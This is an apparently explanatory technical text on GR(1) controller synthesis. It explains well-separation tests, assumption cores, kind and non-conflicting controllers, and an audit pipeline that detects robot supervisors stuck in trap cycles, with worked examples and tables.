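Two lines of the forklift's specification caused it to stop for ever on its station, though no recording could have shown this. An engineer can find such a conflict before building a controller by checking whether the specification is well-separated, a property Klein and Pnueli introduced in 2010. A specification is well-separated if no system can force the environment to violate its assumptions from any reachable state. The definition concerns only the assumptions, not the guarantees. The lift specification is well-separated, but the arbiter specification is not.

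In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016), Maoz and Ringert developed an automatic check for non-well-separation and ran it on 79 specifications. They found that the problem was common and that their tools could identify it and its causes efficiently. Six of the ten student teams that Ma'ayan and Maoz followed also mentioned it. The teams met unrealizability more often, but a tool reports that at once, whereas a specification that is not well-separated still yields a controller. In many cases the students discovered the problem only after watching the controller run for some time. One team wrote that its specification was realizable, yet the running controller met none of the guarantees.

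### A game with an impossible goal

Maoz and Ringert's test needs no new algorithm. As *Realizability Is Not Enough* explains, it turns the question into an ordinary GR(1) game by keeping all the assumptions and replacing the guarantees:

- The initial guarantee becomes "true", so the system may start with any outputs.
- The safety guarantee becomes "true", so the system may make any move at any time.
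- The liveness guarantee becomes "false", so the system would have to make an impossible condition hold infinitely often.

In this game, the system can't lose by making an illegal move or win by meeting its guarantees, so it wins a run only if an assumption fails in that run. The system can therefore force a violation from any state where it has a winning strategy, even if the environment does all it can to keep the assumptions. The last step is to check whether any of these states is reachable. If one is, the specification is not well-separated.

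The test usually takes less computation than synthesis. With only one liveness guarantee, the bound for a GR(1) game falls from m · n · N² to m · N².

### The test by hand

A small example comes from the user guide that Tel Aviv University publishes for Spectra, its specification language and synthesis toolset. A robot has a sensor that reports whether it is at a station, and a motor that the controller can stop or run. Two of the assumptions are:

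> always eventually *station*
>
> always (if *stopped*, then next *station* = *station*)

The station assumption is that the robot keeps finding stations. The standstill assumption is the same as in the forklift's specification. The guide's motor can run forward or backward, but the direction doesn't affect these two assumptions, so the game has four states.

| Sensor | Motor | What the sensor may report next | Can the system prevent every later station report? |
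|---|---|---|---|
| station | stopped | station | no |
| station | running | either | no |
| no station | running | either | no |
| no station | stopped | no station | yes, by leaving the motor off |

The system has to make the station assumption fail by reaching a set of states without a station and keeping the play there forever. It can't win by leaving the environment without a legal move, because the environment has one in every state.

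The algorithm starts with the largest candidate set, the two states in which the sensor reports no station. It then removes every state from which the environment can force the system out of the set. It removes the state with the motor running, because the sensor may report a station at the next step. When the motor is stopped, the sensor must again report no station and the system can leave the motor off, so the algorithm keeps this state and the system wins from it.

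Next, the algorithm looks for other states from which the system can force the play into the winning state. It finds none, because in each of the other three states the sensor may report a station at the next step. The search therefore ends with one winning state. The specification fails the test because the play can reach this state in the first round, if the sensor reports no station and the controller stops the motor.

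The engineer could repair it by weakening the station assumption:

> always eventually (*station* or *stopped*)

Now a stopped robot satisfies the assumption wherever it is. The only remaining candidate for a winning state is the one in which the robot is driving between stations, and the environment can escape from it as before. The system therefore has no winning states, and the specification passes. A controller that must deliver cargo at stations can no longer avoid deliveries by parking between them, but it can still rely on reaching a station if it keeps driving.

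### When the violation happens and what kind it is

The diagnosis distinguishes between violations that the system can force whatever the environment initially chooses and violations that it can force only from some states reached later. It also identifies whether the failed assumption is an initial, safety or liveness assumption. Excluding initial assumptions, this gives four combinations.

| Assumption that fails | From every initial choice | Only from some reachable states |
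|---|---|---|
| safety | a robot that drops its cargo while backing up | a robot that enters its repair station while the engine has a fault |
| liveness | the arbiter that never grants a request | the robot that parks between stations |

The robot that drops its cargo while backing up comes from the same example in the Spectra guide. The specification has a second sensor, for cargo. Under the specification, dropping cargo makes this sensor report cargo at the next step, and backing up clears it at the next step. A controller that gives both commands at once leaves the environment without a legal move. It can do this in the first round, whatever the environment chose at the start.

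One of Ma'ayan and Maoz's student teams wrote the specification with the engine fault. The students assumed that the fault was gone whenever the robot was at its point of origin. But the environment sets its inputs before the controller moves the robot, so if it reports a fault and the controller then moves the robot to the origin, the assumption is false at that step. This violation is possible only from some states, because it can't happen if the environment never reports a fault. The students corrected the assumption by requiring the fault to disappear one step after the robot arrives.

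In a GR(1) specification, the controller can't influence whether the initial assumptions hold, because they mention only inputs, which the environment sets before the controller acts. They are bound to fail only if they contradict one another, so that the environment has no legal way to start.

A violation of the environment's assumptions is more serious if the system can force it from every initial choice. The specification is then realizable whatever its liveness guarantees are, unless a safety guarantee prevents this, so the engineer can't tell from the answer "realizable" whether a controller can achieve the robot's goals. If the system can force the violation only from some states, the environment can avoid those states. The controller then has to achieve the goals in some runs but can avoid doing so in others, and an engineer who tests only a few runs may miss the problem.

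The problem is easier to spot at run time when the environment violates a safety assumption, because the Spectra program that executes controllers prints a warning. It can't do so for a liveness assumption.

### Finding the assumptions responsible

A specification may have dozens of assumptions, so an engineer also needs to know which of them conflict. Maoz and Ringert compute a core, a minimal set of assumptions that still fails the test. A simple way to find a core is to delete one assumption at a time and repeat the test. If the remaining assumptions still fail, the deleted one stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. The search ends when deleting any one of the remaining assumptions would make the test succeed.

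The robot in the Spectra guide has five assumptions, which concern stations, standstill, dropping, backing up, and lifting, which clears the cargo sensor. The guide gives the station and standstill assumptions as the core, but the assumptions about dropping and backing up form another core because they conflict on their own. Which core a search finds depends on the order in which it deletes assumptions. If an engineer repaired only the station assumption before synthesis, the controller could still force a violation in the first round, so the test is worth running again after every repair.

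An engineer can also introduce a conflict by making the assumptions more accurate. One of the guide's well-separated specifications is for a lift that serves eleven floors. It assumes that the lift never moves against the current command, that a request stays in place until the lift has answered it, and that the lift eventually reaches the requested floor once the controller has commanded it to move in the right direction. The lift can satisfy these assumptions because the specification doesn't limit how far it travels in one step, so it can arrive immediately.

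Suppose an engineer adds the assumption that the lift moves at most one floor per step, because real lifts don't jump between floors. If someone requests a floor two levels up, the controller can command "up" once and "down" forever after. The assumptions then require the lift to reach the requested floor but no longer allow it to climb there. Each assumption is reasonable, but the specification is no longer well-separated. As in the forklift example, one step in the right direction commits the environment to a result that takes several steps, and the controller can stop giving the commands needed to reach it.

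Engineers can run these checks from a menu in the editor. *Spectra* (2019), which presents the language, describes tools that display the type of non-well-separation, compute a strategy that forces the violation, and highlight a core in the specification's text. Ma'ayan and Maoz's students used the cores and strategies a great deal and often found them helpful. As the specifications grew, though, the cores and strategies could take a long time to compute and became hard to read. One team got a strategy with more than 150 states and found it practically impossible to follow. A core is usually the better place to start because it points to lines the engineer wrote.

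### A second robot that gets stuck

Ehlers and Raman had already described a similar test in 2014. They add an impossible liveness guarantee to the specification but keep its other guarantees. If the system can still win from a position, it must be able to make an assumption fail from there. Their tool reports these positions so that the engineer can compare them with what they expected.

Ehlers and Raman give an example with two robots in a small grid of cells. The controller steers the primary robot, which must keep travelling between the lower left and lower right corners. The secondary robot is part of the environment. It may not move into the cell the primary robot occupies, and the primary robot may not choose the cell the secondary robot is about to enter. To prevent the robots from blocking each other forever, they assume that when the two are adjacent and the primary robot stays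 put, the secondary robot will eventually move.

The specification is realizable, and the system wins from every position in the grid. Adding the impossible guarantee reveals a problem that these results don't show, because some positions remain winning. If the secondary robot is in the top row and the primary robot is one cell to its right, the primary robot can trap it. The secondary robot then can't move, which violates the assumption that it will. A synthesized controller could deliberately steer the primary robot to cause this, and would then no longer have to travel between the corners.

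Ehlers and Raman repaired the specification by exempting the top row, so that the secondary robot satisfies the assumption whenever it is there. The specification stayed realizable, and the system could no longer force a violation of the assumption from any position. They don't regard every position that allows this as a mistake. Sometimes the assumptions allow an input that could never occur in the intended environment, and an engineer may not mind what the controller does after receiving it.

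Because Ehlers and Raman keep the safety guarantees, their test can give a different answer from the test for well-separation, as another of their examples shows. A controller has to record in an output *r* whether an input *p* has been true an odd number of times. The environment may set another input, *q*, only when *r* is true, and it must set *q* at least once every two steps. The controller could force the environment to break one of these assumptions by holding *r* false for two steps in a row, but it would have to count wrongly to do so.

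The test for well-separation replaces the guarantee about counting with "true", so it reports that the controller can force the assumptions to fail. Ehlers and Raman's test keeps the guarantee, and as long as the controller counts correctly, the environment can choose *p* so that *r* becomes true and stays true. Under strict semantics, their answer is closer to what a correct controller can do. Well-separation has the advantage of depending only on the assumptions, so a specification that passes will still pass after the engineer changes the guarantees.

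The difference matters because synthesis tools add many variables like *r* to track past events, as *pending* does for the arbiter. A test that let the system set these variables freely would report violations that no correct controller could cause. Maoz and Ringert extended their analysis to specifications with past-time operators and common patterns, which need such variables.

Ehlers and Raman also look for assumptions that an engineer can simply delete. They call an assumption superfluous if it has none of the following effects:

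- It makes an unrealizable specification realizable.
- It lets the system win from more positions.
- It shortens the way from some position to a goal, counted in the number of times the robot has to wait for the environment.
- It shortens the way to the next goal from a position that a synthesized controller might actually reach.

They apply this analysis to the robot that may have to wait at closed doors. Its workspace has two doors, each with its own assumption. The specification is realizable without either assumption, so deleting them one at a time and checking realizability would suggest that both are useless. The finer analysis shows that the assumption about the bottom door helps with both of the robot's goals, whereas the one about the top door makes no difference to any controller that the GR(1) algorithm would compute. An engineer can safely delete such an assumption, which leaves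 one fewer that a controller could make fail. Finding one may also alert the engineer to a requirement they forgot to write, such as a task behind the top door.

### Kind controllers

A specification that fails the test may be hard to repair, especially if the core is large or someone else wrote the assumptions. Gorenstein and colleagues therefore leave the specification as it is and change the synthesis. Their *kind* controllers never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption.

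Suppose the guarantee for the station-finding robot is that it delivers cargo at a station infinitely often. An ordinary synthesis tool may return a controller that parks the robot between two stations and never delivers anything. A kind controller may stop there for a while, but it has to drive on eventually, because otherwise the sensor could never report a station again. If the robot keeps finding stations, the controller has to keep delivering cargo.

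Some realizable specifications have no kind controller. The robot with all five assumptions can force the environment to violate an assumption in the first round, so its specification would be realizable even if it required the motor to be on and off at the same time, infinitely often. A kind controller could not satisfy that requirement, because it would have to let the environment keep its assumptions. Every correct controller for such a specification depends on blocking the environment in some situation, so the engineer has to change the specification.

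Even where a kind controller exists, repairing the specification may be preferable, because a kind controller leaves the environment able to satisfy the assumptions as written but doesn't make them true. A kind controller would have kept the forklift from stopping forever on its station, but an engineer reading the departure assumption would still have misunderstood how the forklift moves.

Gorenstein and colleagues also contributed heuristics that detect non-well-separation faster. They found both contributions effective on benchmarks from the literature. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking and Related Analyses* (Yatskan, Shevrin and Maoz, 2025) added more heuristics to Spectra, including some specifically for this test. Others choose a better initial order for the variables or discard intermediate results that an algorithm doesn't need. On hundreds of specifications,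 these heuristics made realizability checking at least twice as fast on average. Speed matters because the students ran such analyses after nearly every change, and those whose specifications had grown large began to avoid them.

### What a failed or passed test means

A specification that fails the test permits a controller to falsify the assumptions, but a controller synthesized from it may never do so. For the arbiter, a tool could return the controller that always grants or the one that never grants. The test result is the same in both cases because the test checks only the specification.

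To find out what a particular controller does, an engineer has to examine it. Its moves are fixed, so only the environment has choices left. The controller's strategy is non-conflicting if, from every state it can reach, the environment can continue in a way that satisfies all the environment's assumptions. Some synthesis methods build only controllers of this kind. *Realizability Is Not Enough* uses the test for well-separation only to diagnose the specification, and its software rejects controllers based on a separate audit of each strategy.

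Passing the test is stronger evidence than failing it, because a pass means that no controller a tool could build from the specification can force an assumption to fail. The specification can still be wrong, however. All of Ma'ayan and Maoz's students reported bugs in specifications that were both realizable and well-separated. One team had written assumptions where it needed guarantees, which left part of the controller's job to the environment. The mistake affected neither realizability nor well-separation, so the tools did not report it.

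The test also can't detect a controller that avoids its task without making any assumption fail, like the one that never declares itself ready for the "move it" signal. The docking station specification in the Spectra guide rules this out by requiring the controller to be ready infinitely often. Without that guarantee, the specification would still be well-separated, because an environment that never requests docking satisfies its assumption.

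## Robot supervisors that are correct and get stuck

David Conner and nine colleagues at Christopher Newport University built an audit into a pipeline for robot software to check individual controllers as well as specifications. *Realizability Is Not Enough* describes their work. The pipeline synthesizes supervisors, controllers that decide what a robot does next while other programs do the driving, grasping or flying. In several experiments, the synthesis tool returned a correct supervisor that could enter a cycle from which the robot could never finish its task.

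### From capabilities to a state machine

The engineer describes the robot as a set of capabilities, such as moving to a room or picking up an object. A program carries out each capability and reports either "completed" or "failure". A configuration file can add preconditions, effects and mandatory follow-up actions. For example, it can require the supervisor to log every failed move before trying again.

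From these descriptions the pipeline generates a GR(1) specification. The supervisor is the system and chooses which capability to activate, while the environment chooses the outcomes. The generated safety conditions include one guarantee and two assumptions:

- Until the task ends, the supervisor activates exactly one capability at each step.
- An activated capability reports exactly one outcome at the next step.
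- A capability that the supervisor has not activated reports no outcome.

Slugs then synthesizes a strategy. The pipeline checks it, merges states that behave alike and translates the result into a state machine for FlexBE, an engine for running high-level behaviours on robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS 2).

The team tried the pipeline in four domains, two of which had two versions, for a total of six comparisons. A coffee maker repeatedly waits for a button press, grinds and brews; its actions can fail in one version but not in the other. A farmer takes a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers without leaving the goat alone with the wolf or the corn. A simulated mobile robot fetches butter and bread from the kitchen and puts them on the dining table; one version ignores doors, and the other requires the robot to open the fridge and the pantry first. A quadcopter plans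 a route through four gates, flies it and returns home.

### Two ways to handle retries

The mobile robot's goal is "always eventually *finished*", where *finished* stays true once the supervisor has set it. If the environment could report failure every time, no supervisor could reach this goal, so the specification needs an assumption about repeated attempts. The team compared two formulations of this assumption.

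*Fair-Outcome* adds a liveness assumption for each capability that can fail. For moving, it reads:

> always eventually (if *move active*, then next *move completed*)

*System-Goal* adds no assumption and weakens the guarantee instead. If moving and grabbing were the only capabilities that could fail, the guarantee would be:

> always eventually (*finished*, or (*move active* and next not *move completed*), or (*grab active* and next not *grab completed*))

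If only finitely many failures occur, the supervisor can satisfy this guarantee only by finishing the task. If failures recur forever, the guarantee holds even if *finished* never becomes true, including when some attempts succeed between failures.

The implication in Fair-Outcome is true at every step where *move active* is false. The mobile robot and the farmer must log each failed move, and the move is not active during the logging step. The environment can therefore make every move fail and still satisfy Fair-Outcome. The supervisor can't reach its goal if every move fails, so the specification is unrealizable. The coffee maker doesn't have this problem, because its supervisor can retry a failed action immediately and keep it active until it succeeds.

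*Pending memory* is an optional repair. It gives each capability that can fail a flag, which is an output of the supervisor. The flag turns true when the supervisor activates the capability, stays true after a failure and turns false on completion, unless the supervisor activates the capability again at that step. At all other times it keeps its value. The paper gives this example for grinding coffee:

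| Step | Supervisor activates grinding | Reported outcome | *Grind pending* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | none | false |
| 1 | yes | none | true |
| 2 | no | failure | true |
| 3 | yes | none | true |
| 4 | no | completed | false |
| 5 | no | none | false |

The Fair-Outcome assumption then uses the flag in place of the activation:

> always eventually (if *move pending*, then next *move completed*)

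A logging step no longer satisfies the assumption, because the flag stays true while the supervisor logs the failure. An environment that makes every move fail now violates the assumption if the supervisor keeps retrying.

### A robot that never moves again

The flag also lets the supervisor avoid its task, much as the arbiter does by withholding its grants. If a move fails and the supervisor never activates moving again, the flag stays true forever, and the environment can't report a completed move because the supervisor hasn't activated one. The assumption then fails, so the supervisor meets its specification without finishing the task.

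The team found this behaviour in a 108-state strategy for the mobile robot without doors. States 72, 73 and 83 form a closed cycle in which the supervisor keeps activating the capability that puts down an item. The run stays in these three states whether the environment reports success or failure. The supervisor never activates moving again, *move pending* stays true, and *finished* is false in all three states.

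Every run that enters the cycle violates the assumption about moving, but strict semantics allows this because both sides still satisfy their safety conditions. The strategy contains eleven other such traps.

An obvious repair is to require the supervisor to keep trying:

> always eventually (if *move pending*, then *move active*)

The team added this guarantee for every capability with a flag, and the synthesis tool returned a strategy with the same states and transitions as before. The added guarantee is a liveness guarantee, and the failed assumption releases the supervisor from all of its liveness guarantees. The team mentions an alternative design that uses safety rules for retries, with an explicit way to abort.

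### Forced failure and permitted failure

A robot may never finish because it has forced an assumption to fail, or because the specification allows the robot's capabilities to fail forever. The experiments include both cases, as well as one in which the environment wins.

| Formulation | What can go wrong | Does the supervisor force an assumption to fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-Outcome without pending memory | the environment makes every move fail, so no correct supervisor exists | no, the environment keeps its assumptions and wins |
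| Fair-Outcome with pending memory | the supervisor enters a cycle from which it can't reach the goal | yes, it makes a liveness assumption impossible to satisfy |
| System-Goal | capabilities keep failing and the task never ends | no, the guarantee permits endless failure |

The team traced the forced failure in detail only for the mobile robot, but the same conclusion holds for every such trap under Fair-Outcome, where the liveness guarantee is to reach the goal infinitely often. If a correct supervisor enters a region from which it can't do so, every continuation violates the guarantee. Because the supervisor is correct, every continuation must also violate an assumption.

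Under System-Goal, a robot with a broken gripper may try to pick up the butter forever. The environment could let the next attempt succeed, and the supervisor would then continue the task. An engineer may want the robot to give up and call for help after ten attempts, but the specification doesn't require this.

### How the auditor finds a trap

The auditor examines the strategy as a finite graph before the pipeline merges any states. It first visits every reachable state and checks that the supervisor never activates two capabilities at once, that each activation leads to exactly one outcome, and that every state has a successor.

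It then looks for traps in four steps:

1. It groups states that can all reach one another.
2. It finds the groups that contain both a cycle and a goal state. A run can visit the goal infinitely often only in such a group.
3. It works backwards and marks every group from which a path leads to one of these.
4. It reports any unmarked group that contains a cycle.

The team proves that if the first check finds no defect, the auditor reports a trap exactly when some reachable state has no path to a recurring goal. In the main experiments, each audit of an unmerged strategy took at most about 75 milliseconds.

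The engineer has to tell the auditor what counts as the goal. For the coffee maker it is a completed brew, and for the farmer and the mobile robot it is *finished*. For the quadcopter it is *finished* or *failed*, since a supervisor that aborts the flight and lands has also ended properly.

### Results of the six comparisons

Each cell of the table gives the pipeline's output first, then the result of the well-separation test. The System-Goal column is for specifications without pending memory.

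| Comparison | System-Goal | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with pending memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker, no failures | executable, passed | executable, passed | executable, passed |
| Coffee maker with failures | executable, passed | executable, passed | executable, failed |
| River crossing | executable, passed | unrealizable, failed | executable, failed |
| Mobile robot, no doors | executable, failed | unrealizable, failed | trap, failed |
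| Mobile robot with doors | executable, failed | unrealizable, failed | trap, failed |
| Quadcopter | executable, passed | executable, passed | trap, failed |

The team also varied how the specification represents capabilities. The *one-hot* encoding uses a separate true-or-false signal for each capability, and the *enumerated* encoding uses a single number to select one. The enumerated encoding was usually faster but did not remove the traps. For the mobile robot with doors, the Fair-Outcome results come only from the enumerated encoding, because the one-hot runs did not finish within ten hours.

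Only the System-Goal formulation without pending memory gave an executable supervisor in all six comparisons under both encodings, and the team recommends it as the default. Adding pending memory to System-Goal caused no traps, but one synthesis run, for the mobile robot with doors, exceeded the time limit.

Fair-Outcome without pending memory works for the quadcopter because its goal is more lenient. If a capability keeps failing, the supervisor can abort or make a recovery landing, so it doesn't need the capability to succeed. This result therefore doesn't show whether the quadcopter completes its mission.

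With pending memory, the auditor found a trap in all 44 Fair-Outcome strategies for the mobile robot without doors, which covered both encodings and 22 variable declaration orders. It also rejected the strategy for the version with doors and both strategies for the quadcopter, which could get stuck too. Establishing that the two quadcopter specifications were realizable had taken 9.4 hours for one and 16.6 hours, on a faster machine, for the other.

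The time and memory used in synthesis would have given an engineer little reason to suspect that the robot could get stuck. For the mobile robot without doors, peak memory use was within 6% of that for System-Goal, and checking realizability took 1.4 to 2 times as long.

The team flew a larger quadcopter, the PiHawk, more than a dozen times with System-Goal supervisors. On several flights, the quadcopter briefly lost the external signal that tracks its position, and its onboard software aborted the trajectory. Each time, the supervisor logged the failure, then landed and disarmed the quadcopter. These flights show that the state machines can run on real hardware, but the team did not record enough data to estimate their reliability.

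### Why only the audit stops deployment

The mobile robot fails the well-separation test even under System-Goal, where the auditor finds nothing wrong. The reason is an assumption that the robot never carries the snacks together with another item:

> always not (*snacks carried* and *another item carried*)

A safety guarantee requires the supervisor not to pick up an item while carrying one, but the test removes all guarantees, so in the test's game the system can grab two items in succession. If both attempts succeed, the play reaches a state that already violates the assumption, and the environment has no legal move. The test therefore detects a forced violation of a safety assumption, but only for a supervisor that violates its guarantee.

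The team rewrote this assumption and five similar ones to restrict the next state instead of the current one. The robot starts with nothing in its gripper, so both versions allow the same infinite runs. Seven specifications for the robot without doors, including one written by hand, had been realizable but not well-separated. After the change, five of them passed the test, and the synthesis tool returned exactly the same strategies as before, so the original warnings did not indicate a fault in these five supervisors. The other two, which used Fair-Outcome with pending memory, still failed because of their liveness assumptions, and their strategies still contained the traps.

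If the pipeline had stopped at every failed well-separation test, it would have rejected these five supervisors. It would also have rejected the coffee maker and the river crossing with Fair-Outcome and pending memory, whose strategies passed the audit. A failed audit, by contrast, shows a defect in the strategy that the robot would run. The pipeline therefore reports a failed test as a warning and builds no state machine after a failed audit. Engineers can make the warning fatal too, but the team left that option off in all its experiments.

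If an audit is unfinished, the pipeline still builds the state machine for inspection and testing but marks the audit as incomplete. The team advises against deploying such a supervisor unless the designer explicitly accepts the risk.

The warning is useful even when an audit finds no problem, because the audit covers only one strategy. If an engineer reorders the variables and runs synthesis again, the tool may return a different strategy that exploits the weakness in the specification.

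A clean audit also doesn't establish that the robot will reach its goal. The auditor accepts a cycle if some path leads out of it to the goal, even if the environment can keep the robot from ever taking that path. The auditor doesn't check that the programs behind the capabilities report the right outcomes or that the physical robot behaves as the specification describes.

*Realizability Is Not Enough* also does not show whether an audited strategy always lets the environment satisfy its assumptions. A supervisor could stop trying to move after one failure, violate the assumption about moving, and still pass the audit if some outcome of its remaining actions led to the goal. Only a non-conflicting strategy rules this out.

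## A robot in a maze that blocks the other robot

The audit in *Realizability Is Not Enough* can reject a bad supervisor only after a tool has synthesized it. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) instead changed the synthesis algorithm so that it returns a non-conflicting strategy whenever one exists. They added it to Slugs and compared it with the standard algorithm on a maze where two robots have to get past each other.

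### Two robots and one passage

The maze has three columns and two rows.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | goal of the controlled robot | free | goal of the other robot |
| Lower row | start and goal of the other robot | free | start and goal of the controlled robot |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. In each round, the other robot, which is the environment, first moves by at most one cell. The controlled robot sees this move and then also moves by at most one cell. Neither robot may enter an occupied cell.

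The controlled robot has to visit both of its goals infinitely often. No controller could ensure this if the other robot were free to stand in a middle cell for ever. Majumdar and colleagues therefore assume that the other robot visits its own two goals infinitely often, which means that it always leaves the middle column eventually. The specification is then realizable, and the intended strategy is easy to describe:

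1. Wait in the lower right corner until the other robot has passed through the lower middle cell into the upper row.
2. Move to the lower middle cell and wait until the other robot reaches the upper right corner.
3. Move up, and then left to the goal.
4. Return in the same way after the other robot has gone back to the lower row.

The standard algorithm returned a different strategy, with only ten states. If the other robot stays in its corner in the first round, the controlled robot moves to the lower middle cell and never leaves. This blocks the other robot's only way out, so it can't reach its goal in the upper right. If the other robot sets off at once, the controlled robot waits for it to reach the upper row, then drives to the other robot's goal in the lower left corner and stays there forever.

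In both cases the controlled robot never reaches the upper left corner, and the specification holds only because the other robot can't satisfy the assumption made about it. Strict semantics allows this strategy because parking violates no safety guarantee.

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, had found the same behaviour in a workspace of 15 by 8 cells and independently developed a GR(1) algorithm to prevent it. Their robot has to patrol between two cells without hitting a moving obstacle, which may be a person or another robot. The assumption is that the obstacle eventually moves away if the two have been next to each other for a long time. When the obstacle was in a corner, the robot drove to its goal only if the goal was already very close. Otherwise it drove to the obstacle and kept it in the corner.

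An engineer could repair such a specification by adding an exception to the assumption, as with the forklift. Ehlers and colleagues object that there may be many such cases and they are hard to find, so having to write an exception for each would remove the benefit of synthesis. With a different algorithm, the engineer can leave the specification unchanged.

### Non-conflicting strategies

Majumdar and colleagues keep the usual requirement that every play satisfies "if A then G", and add a requirement on the strategy *f*:

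> pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A))

L(f) is the set of infinite plays that can arise when the system follows *f*, and L(A) is the set of plays that satisfy the liveness assumptions. The operator pfx gives all finite beginnings of the plays in a set. The safety assumptions don't appear because they are already rules of the game.

Every beginning on the right-hand side is also on the left, so the two sides are equal exactly when every finite play that can arise under *f* has an infinite continuation, also under *f*, in which the environment satisfies all its liveness assumptions. The ten-state strategy fails this test once the controlled robot has parked. The intended strategy passes because the other robot can always complete its journey.

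If the other robot never leaves its first corner, the controlled robot waits forever under the intended strategy, and neither robot reaches its other goal. The strategy is still non-conflicting because the other robot could have left at any time.

Supervisory control had this requirement long before reactive synthesis did. In this theory, which Ramadge and Wonham proposed in 1987, a supervisor restricts the events that a machine or process can produce. If the process never terminates, the supervisor must by definition leave it able to satisfy its own liveness conditions. In *On the Relation between Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes* (2017), Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar proved that an engineer can recast a reactive synthesis problem as a supervisory control problem and turn any solution back into a controller that doesn't falsify the assumptions about its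 environment. The maze algorithm adapts this approach to GR(1). Later, *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) reduced the supervisory problem to obliging games, in which a controller must win and also leave its opponent a way to help it meet a further condition.

### Why no LTL formula expresses the requirement

A linear temporal logic (LTL) formula is true or false of a single run, and a controller satisfies the formula if it is true of all the controller's runs. But whether a strategy is non-conflicting depends on what else the environment could have done.

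Suppose the controlled robot is parked in the lower left corner and the other robot stays in the upper middle cell forever. This run can arise under the ten-state strategy, where the controlled robot never leaves the corner. It can also arise under a strategy that keeps the controlled robot parked only until the other robot reaches the upper right corner, then returns it to its starting corner and follows the intended strategy. This second strategy is non-conflicting, because the other robot can go to the upper right corner at any time. A formula must have the same truth value on this run whichever strategy produced it.

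The argument extends to every run in which the controlled robot stays parked in that corner. For each such run, there is a non-conflicting strategy under which the controlled robot stays only while the other robot moves as it does in that run, and leaves as soon as the other robot deviates. A formula that accepts all runs of all non-conflicting strategies therefore accepts all these runs, so it can't exclude a controller that parks there permanently.

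Majumdar and colleagues make the same point with a graph in which an assumption state is reachable from everywhere. Removing all but one infinite path makes the graph conflicting, although its only remaining run was also a run of the original graph. The requirement is that at every point of every run, some continuation reaches an assumption state. LTL has no operator for "some continuation", so expressing this requirement takes a logic that can refer to alternative futures, such as CTL\*.

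An engineer can still write a stronger LTL specification that rules out blocking, but it may be too strong for any controller to satisfy. For example, "A and G" would require the controlled robot to ensure that the other robot visits its corners, which is impossible because the other robot may stand still.

### How the standard algorithm accepts blocking

With one liveness assumption and one liveness guarantee, the algorithm works with two sets of game states: *assumption states*, where the assumption's condition is true, and *goal states*, where the guarantee's condition is true. The system wins a play that visits goal states infinitely often or assumption states only finitely often.

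Let force(S) be the set of states from which the system can ensure that the next state is in S. On the system's turn, one available move into S is enough. On the environment's turn, every permitted move must lead into S. The standard algorithm computes the winning states with three nested fixed points:

> νZ. μY. νX. [goal ∩ force(Z)] ∪ force(Y) ∪ [no assumption ∩ force(X)]

The symbols ν and μ stand for two ways of computing a set. For a greatest fixed point, ν, the algorithm starts with all states and removes those that don't satisfy the formula until nothing changes. For a least fixed point, μ, it starts with no states and adds those that do. Whenever an outer set changes, the algorithm computes the inner ones again. A state can belong to the result for one of three reasons:

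- **Goal:** the play is in a goal state, and the system can keep it among the winning states, from which it can reach a goal again.
- **Progress:** the system can force the play into a state that an earlier round added to Y, and so bring it closer to a goal.
- **Waiting:** the play is not in an assumption state, and the system can keep it in X.

The algorithm needs the waiting condition because the controlled robot can't force any progress while the other robot is in the way. It can wait, though, because the assumption implies that the other robot will move on.

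However, X is a greatest fixed point, so a state stays in X unless there is a reason to remove it, and there is none if the system can keep the play away from assumption states forever. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish between a controlled robot that waits for the other robot to pass and one that waits in the only cell through which the other robot could pass.

### The fourth fixed point

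Majumdar and colleagues add a least fixed point, W, and tighten the waiting condition:

> νZ. μY. νX. μW. [goal ∩ force(Z)] ∪ force(Y) ∪ [no assumption ∩ possible(W) ∩ force(W ∪ X′)]

X′ is X without the assumption states. The set possible(W) contains every state with at least one permitted move into W, no matter whose turn it is. Majumdar and colleagues combine possible(W) and force(W ∪ X′) into one operator, the conditional predecessor.

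Since W starts empty, the first states to enter it satisfy the goal or progress condition. A waiting state can enter only if some move leads from it to a state already in W. Each waiting state in the final W therefore has a finite chain of possible moves to a goal state or to a state from which the system can force progress. A waiting state in which the controlled robot has permanently blocked the passage has no such chain, so it never enters W.

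The order in which states enter also determines the strategy. Each state gets a rank (i, j), where i is the round of Y and j the step of W in which it first appears. Outside goal states, the controller moves to a state with a lower rank, comparing i first and then j. The environment may raise j, for example when the other robot turns back before the passage. It can't keep doing so if it visits assumption states infinitely often, because the system can force progress from those states.

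### The two algorithms on six states

A six-state game adapted from an example by Schmuck and colleagues shows the effect. State 4 is the only assumption state, and state 5 is the only goal state. Play starts in state 1.

| State | Whose turn | Possible next states | Rank, standard algorithm | Rank, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | 2 | 1 | (2, 4) |
| 2 | environment | 1 or 3 | 1 | (2, 3) |
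| 3 | system | 4 or 6 | 1 | (2, 2) |
| 4 (assumption) | environment | 5 | 2 | (2, 1) |
| 5 (goal) | system | 6 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 6 | environment | 3 | 1 | (2, 3) |

The controller has a real choice only in state 3. If it moves to 4, the play goes on through 5 and 6 and back to 3, so the assumption and the guarantee can both hold. If it always moves to 6, the play alternates between 3 and 6, and both fail.

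In its first round, the standard algorithm starts with all six states in X and removes only state 4. State 5 stays because it is a goal. States 1, 2, 3 and 6 stay because the system can keep the play among them forever without visiting state 4. The five remaining states get rank 1. State 4 gets rank 2 in the next round because it leads to state 5. A controller that follows the ranks won't go from rank 1 to rank 2, so in state 3 it always moves to state 6 and falsifies the assumption.

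The new algorithm finds only state 5 in its first round. The only state with a move to 5 is state 4, which is an assumption state and so can't enter as a waiting state. State 4 enters in the second round because its only move leads to state 5. State 3 can move to 4, states 2 and 6 can move to 3, and state 1 can move to 2, so they enter W in that order. From state 3, the move to 4 lowers the rank and the move to 6 raises it, so the controller moves to 4.

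The environment can still make the assumption fail by returning from state 2 to state 1 every time. But it could go on to state 3 instead, so the controller hasn't forced the failure.

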